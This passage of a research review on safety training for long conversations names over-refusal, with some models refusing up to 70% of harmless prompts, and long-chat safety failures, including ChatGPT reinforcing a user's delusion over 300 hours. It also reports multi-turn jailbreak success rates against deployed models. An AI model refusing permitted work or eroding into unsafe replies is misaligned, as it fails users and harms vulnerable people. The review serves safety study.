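| Direct preference optimisation | 12.2% / 26.7% | 24.7% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 30.5% |
| X-Boundary | 9.2% / 14.8% | 13.7% / 11.9% | 14.5% / 19.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused between a third and a half of these harmless prompts. A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly anything that sounds dangerous. Qwen2.5 7B refused 70% of the harmless prompts after another method, which trained it to make harmful replies less likely without teaching it what to write instead.

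The multi-turn data themselves caused much of this over-refusal. Adding them to single-turn examples raised over-refusal on Qwen2.5 7B from 12.4% to 31.0%. Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects have representations close to those of harmful questions, so training that disturbs one group also disturbs the other.

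Their method, X-Boundary, lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

L = c_r L_r + c_e L_e + c_s L_s

- L_e is the average of max(0, cos(R(x), R₀(x))) over harmful exchanges x. R₀ is the representation before training and R the current one. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so lowering this loss erases the original harmful representation.
- L_r is the average distance between R and R₀ for harmless exchanges and refusals, which it keeps where they were.
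- L_s is similar to L_e, but pushes refusals of harmful requests away from answers to harmless questions that sound risky.

On Qwen2.5 7B, adding 500 examples of those risky-sounding questions with helpful answers lowered over-refusal from 31.0% to 19.4%, and adding L_s lowered it to 11.9%. Attack success rose by less than 3 points in total. Multi-turn training therefore doesn't have to cause heavy over-refusal. Most of it came from data that showed the model when to refuse in conversation but not when to help. One of the four over-refusal tests has the same source as the 500 examples, but over-refusal also fell on the two tests that people wrote.

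General ability usually suffered less. Supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData lowered Mistral 7B's score on a coding test from 34.8% to 27.4%. In *X-Teaming*, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% on school mathematics when trained on general data alone, 33% when SafeMTData was added, and 63% when XGuard-Train was added instead. *MUSE* left Llama 3 8B's knowledge and mathematics scores almost unchanged but lowered its score for ordinary conversation from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10.

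SaFeR-Steer's higher helpfulness scores don't measure how often a model would turn away an ordinary user with a risky-sounding question. The judge's instructions treat a correct refusal as helpful, and the tests come mainly from safety benchmarks, so a model can gain many points by refusing more gracefully.

### Longer conversations

Hu and colleagues report attack success by dialogue length on SafeMT, an independent benchmark. Training helped the 3B model at every length, but it helped less as the dialogues got longer.

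| Turns | Original model | After SaFeR-Steer | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

All these lengths are within the range covered in training. Nearly half of the supervised dialogues and three quarters of those used for reinforcement learning had seven turns or more, so a lack of eight-turn examples can't explain the weaker result at eight turns.

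The rise from 6% to 21% could occur even if the model stayed equally careful throughout the conversation. If the benchmark counts a dialogue as failed after any harmful reply, a constant failure rate of about 3% per turn would produce 6% at two turns and 22% at eight. The original model's results don't fit that pattern, however, because its failure rate fell after four turns. The longer dialogues probably also differ in content from the shorter ones.

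These papers didn't test whether the gains survive in conversations much longer than those in training. *MUSE* used at most five turns in both its training data and its attack. Rahman and colleagues' larger attack budget allowed ten turns, but it also allowed many more attempts, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of extra attempts. Li and colleagues ran the longest attack discussed so far, at 70 turns, but on models trained with single-turn data.

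These conversations also contain few tokens. Rahman and colleagues' successful attacks took about four turns and averaged between roughly 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues capped their reinforcement learning conversations at 10,240 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the average example in Huang and colleagues' *LongSafety*.

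## What deployed models show about long conversations

Most of the experiments used small open models. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini see far more long conversations than any outside researcher, and they may already have closed the gap in their own training. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

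OpenAI's account is good evidence that a deployed product had safety problems in long conversations, since a company has little reason to invent such a fault. But OpenAI gave no figures and didn't identify a cause. A lack of long examples in safety training could produce the pattern it described, but so could a small, constant risk of failure at each reply. The user in the example may also have asked for something different later, in which case the failure isn't strictly erosion.

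### A million words

Some chatbot conversations are far longer than any published training example. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness, and the conversation took 300 hours. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and counted more than a million words (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025).

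That is roughly 1.3 million tokens, at the usual rate of about four tokens for every three English words. It is about 1,300 times the length of the average example in Llama 3's preference data, and about 33 times the average even in *LongSafety*, whose examples researchers made long on purpose.

A model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3.1's, could read only about a tenth of such a transcript at once. When a conversation exceeds the window, the software has to drop or summarise earlier messages, and training on long examples would not let the model read what the software has removed.

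The case shows how long real conversations can get, but it reveals little about why ChatGPT failed. Brooks didn't repeat a request that ChatGPT had refused at the start, and there is no record of how it would have answered his later messages in a new conversation. Google's Gemini helped him break free, but it was a different model as well as a new conversation. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could detect at least some of the harm even while the chat model kept adding to it.

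### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

Two months after its admission, OpenAI reported a large improvement. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. For this test, OpenAI built a new set of long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It based them on real-world scenarios and selected those more likely to make a model fail. The October version of GPT-5 was safer on this test, and OpenAI says its safety also held up better as conversations went on. If so, the update reduced erosion as well as the overall failure rate.

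The 95% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't define reliability. If it means that 95% of replies were safe, and failures were independent, a forty-reply conversation would have an 87% chance of including at least one unsafe reply. If it means that 95% of whole conversations were safe, only one conversation in twenty would include an unsafe reply. Since the cases were unusually hard, we can't use either number to estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

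OpenAI also doesn't say who graded the long conversations. It used both software and clinicians for its other tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes graders that are language models. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading rated the new GPT-5 91% compliant and the previous version 77%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics they graded, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a figure like 95% depends a good deal on whose judgement the grader imitates.

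Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's results from 2026 are more mixed than that warning would suggest.

### An improvement and a regression in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, but a success rate can rise by half only if it starts at two thirds or lower, or at half or lower if OpenAI meant 50 percentage points. On either reading, ChatGPT had been giving the intended response in at most two thirds of these self-harm cases, months after OpenAI reported 95% reliability. The tests were different, and the later one concentrated on conversations where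 the risk emerged gradually. A model can respond well when the user asks openly for instructions and still miss a request that is dangerous only because of something said forty messages earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models, is more informative. A system card is the safety and capability report a developer publishes with a model. This one includes two kinds of self-harm test. In the standard test, a grader checks only the final reply to a fixed conversation. In the dynamic test, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and a grader checks every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that were not unsafe.

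| Model | Self-harm, standard test | Self-harm, dynamic test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The June update improved results on both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then kept almost all of the gain on the standard test but lost more than half of the gain on the dynamic test, where the share of unsafe replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. In a conversation with twenty replies, that would mean about two unsafe replies instead of fewer than one. A developer that ran only the standard test would have missed this increase. The result also suggests that a fix for long conversations doesn't automatically carry over to a new model.

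OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It says it will investigate the difference. The simulated users may be more hostile than real ones. Stamatis and colleagues (2026), in a study of mental health safety tests, criticize small simulated test sets more generally because their relationship to real use is unknown. (Stamatis works for a company that makes a mental health chatbot.) However, real conversations about suicide are rare enough that a short trial could miss a change in them.

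OpenAI doesn't break down the dynamic results by turn, so they can't show whether safe behaviour erodes. A model that gave one unsafe reply in ten from the start would score the same as one that was safe for thirty turns and then consistently unsafe.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on real conversation histories. It took de-identified conversations that people had held with an earlier model and had GPT-5.5 rewrite only the last reply. This keeps the lengths and topics realistic but, as with training on recorded conversations, it can't show whether GPT-5.5 builds on its own earlier mistakes.

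Anthropic reports multi-turn tests separately from single-turn ones, and mostly compares each model with its predecessor. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns, though Anthropic found some of its replies longer and more detailed than desirable. Claude Sonnet 5 was comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, but Anthropic says it tends to raise concerns earlier in the conversation about where a request is heading. That should help against users who approach a harmful aim gradually. These comparisons don't show whether the old and new models both behave well throughout a long conversation or both get worse.

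### What developers say about training on long conversations

OpenAI's May 2026 post comes close to saying that the company trained on longer conversations. It describes training changes that help the model recognise warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation. These changes presumably required multi-turn examples, but the post doesn't give their number or length. The data and training section of the August system card describes sources only in general terms, such as public web pages and material from users and human trainers, and doesn't mention conversation length.

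OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains the clearest statement about training, but it concerns an internal model that works alone on a task for hours or days, not long conversations. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

This result supports part of the argument from missing examples, since a behaviour weakened as the context grew and targeted training restored some of it. But the missing skill was general, because a model that doesn't retain an instruction can't follow it, whether the instruction concerns safety or formatting. The result therefore fits equally well with the view that models handle long contexts poorly in general. OpenAI gives no figures for it, and a coding agent that ignores a restriction is very different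 from a chatbot that stops refusing harmful requests.

### Cisco's tests

Outsiders can test deployed models through the interfaces that developers sell to other companies. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn tests included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model.

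The table shows attack success rates for nine of the models. The last column shows how many independent single-turn attempts would produce the multi-turn rate, using the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. The figures in that column are not from Cisco.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
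| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | Fewer than 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | Fewer than 1 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | Fewer than 1 |

No model resisted every multi-turn attack. Attacks on the five Claude models succeeded less than 4% of the time with single-turn prompts, but 11% to 16% of the time over several turns. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, but ten independent attempts, each with a 2.74% chance of success, would produce the same increase. Real attempts aren't independent, so retries probably explain less of the increase than the last column suggests. Still, dividing the multi-turn rate by the single-turn rate greatly exaggerates the effect of conversation.

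Multi-turn attacks on Amazon's models did 26 to 35 points worse than single-turn attacks, which gives reason to doubt the whole comparison. An attacker in a conversation can open with any prompt that works as a single message, so multi-turn attacks shouldn't do that much worse. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used prompts of different difficulty. Conley and Chang call their evaluation paired because they ran both tests on every model, but they don't describe matching the harmful requests across the two. The choice of prompts may therefore also explain some of the rise for Gemini and GPT-5.4.

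These tests also can't show what happens in long conversations, because the report gives an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation but not the number of turns. The margins of error are calculated as if every attack were a separate trial, but several attacks share a conversation, so the true margins are probably wider. Conley and Chang describe the results as comparative rather than causal. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that protect many finished products.

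Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its summary of the report argues that companies need protection outside the model, and links the findings to its own product, Cisco AI Defense. That doesn't make the rates wrong, but Cisco chose the prompts partly for their high success rates and used its own process to decide which attacks had succeeded.

### Too many changes at once

Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok from 88% to 43%. Conley and Chang treat this as a change of setting on the same model. If they are right, the training data were identical in both tests, so the drop came from something other than the length of Grok's safety examples.

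Developers rarely change one thing at a time either. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI retrained its default model with help from clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses. It also began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. GPT-5, released that August, also used a new safety training method, which aims for the most helpful reply within safe limits instead of a refusal. OpenAI's long-conversation test probably measured only the model, which would rule out the product changes as an explanation for the results. But it wouldn't separate the effect of longer training examples from the effects of better replies or a different training objective.

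The effect of training is also hard to isolate in the May 2026 update. OpenAI changed the model's policies and training, and also added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. A summary brings an old warning back into the context, so the model depends less on its ability to use text from much earlier. The summaries may have contributed as much as the training to the gain across separate conversations in particular.

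System prompts, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation, also affect how safely a model behaves. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Someone who compared claude.ai before and after an update could easily credit better training for an improvement that came from new instructions.

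OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and that it also refuses fewer harmless requests. Together, these results suggest better judgement and not just more caution. But they don't establish whether longer safety examples helped, because Astra is a new and more capable model and the gain could come from understanding users better.

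A developer could find the cause by repeating Huang and colleagues' comparison on a deployed model, training one copy on safety examples preceded by long conversations and another on the same examples alone. The OpenAI and Anthropic results described here did not come from such a comparison, and neither did Meta's claim that it neutralised many-shot prompts in Llama 3.

Developers could publish the rate of unsafe replies at each turn before and after an update, measured with filters off and the system prompt unchanged, along with the range of conversation lengths in the safety data. This would take less work than a new experiment, and outsiders could at least see whether safe behaviour eroded less when the examples got longer. OpenAI probably has some of these figures already, since it reported in October 2025 that GPT-5's safety held up better over long conversations.
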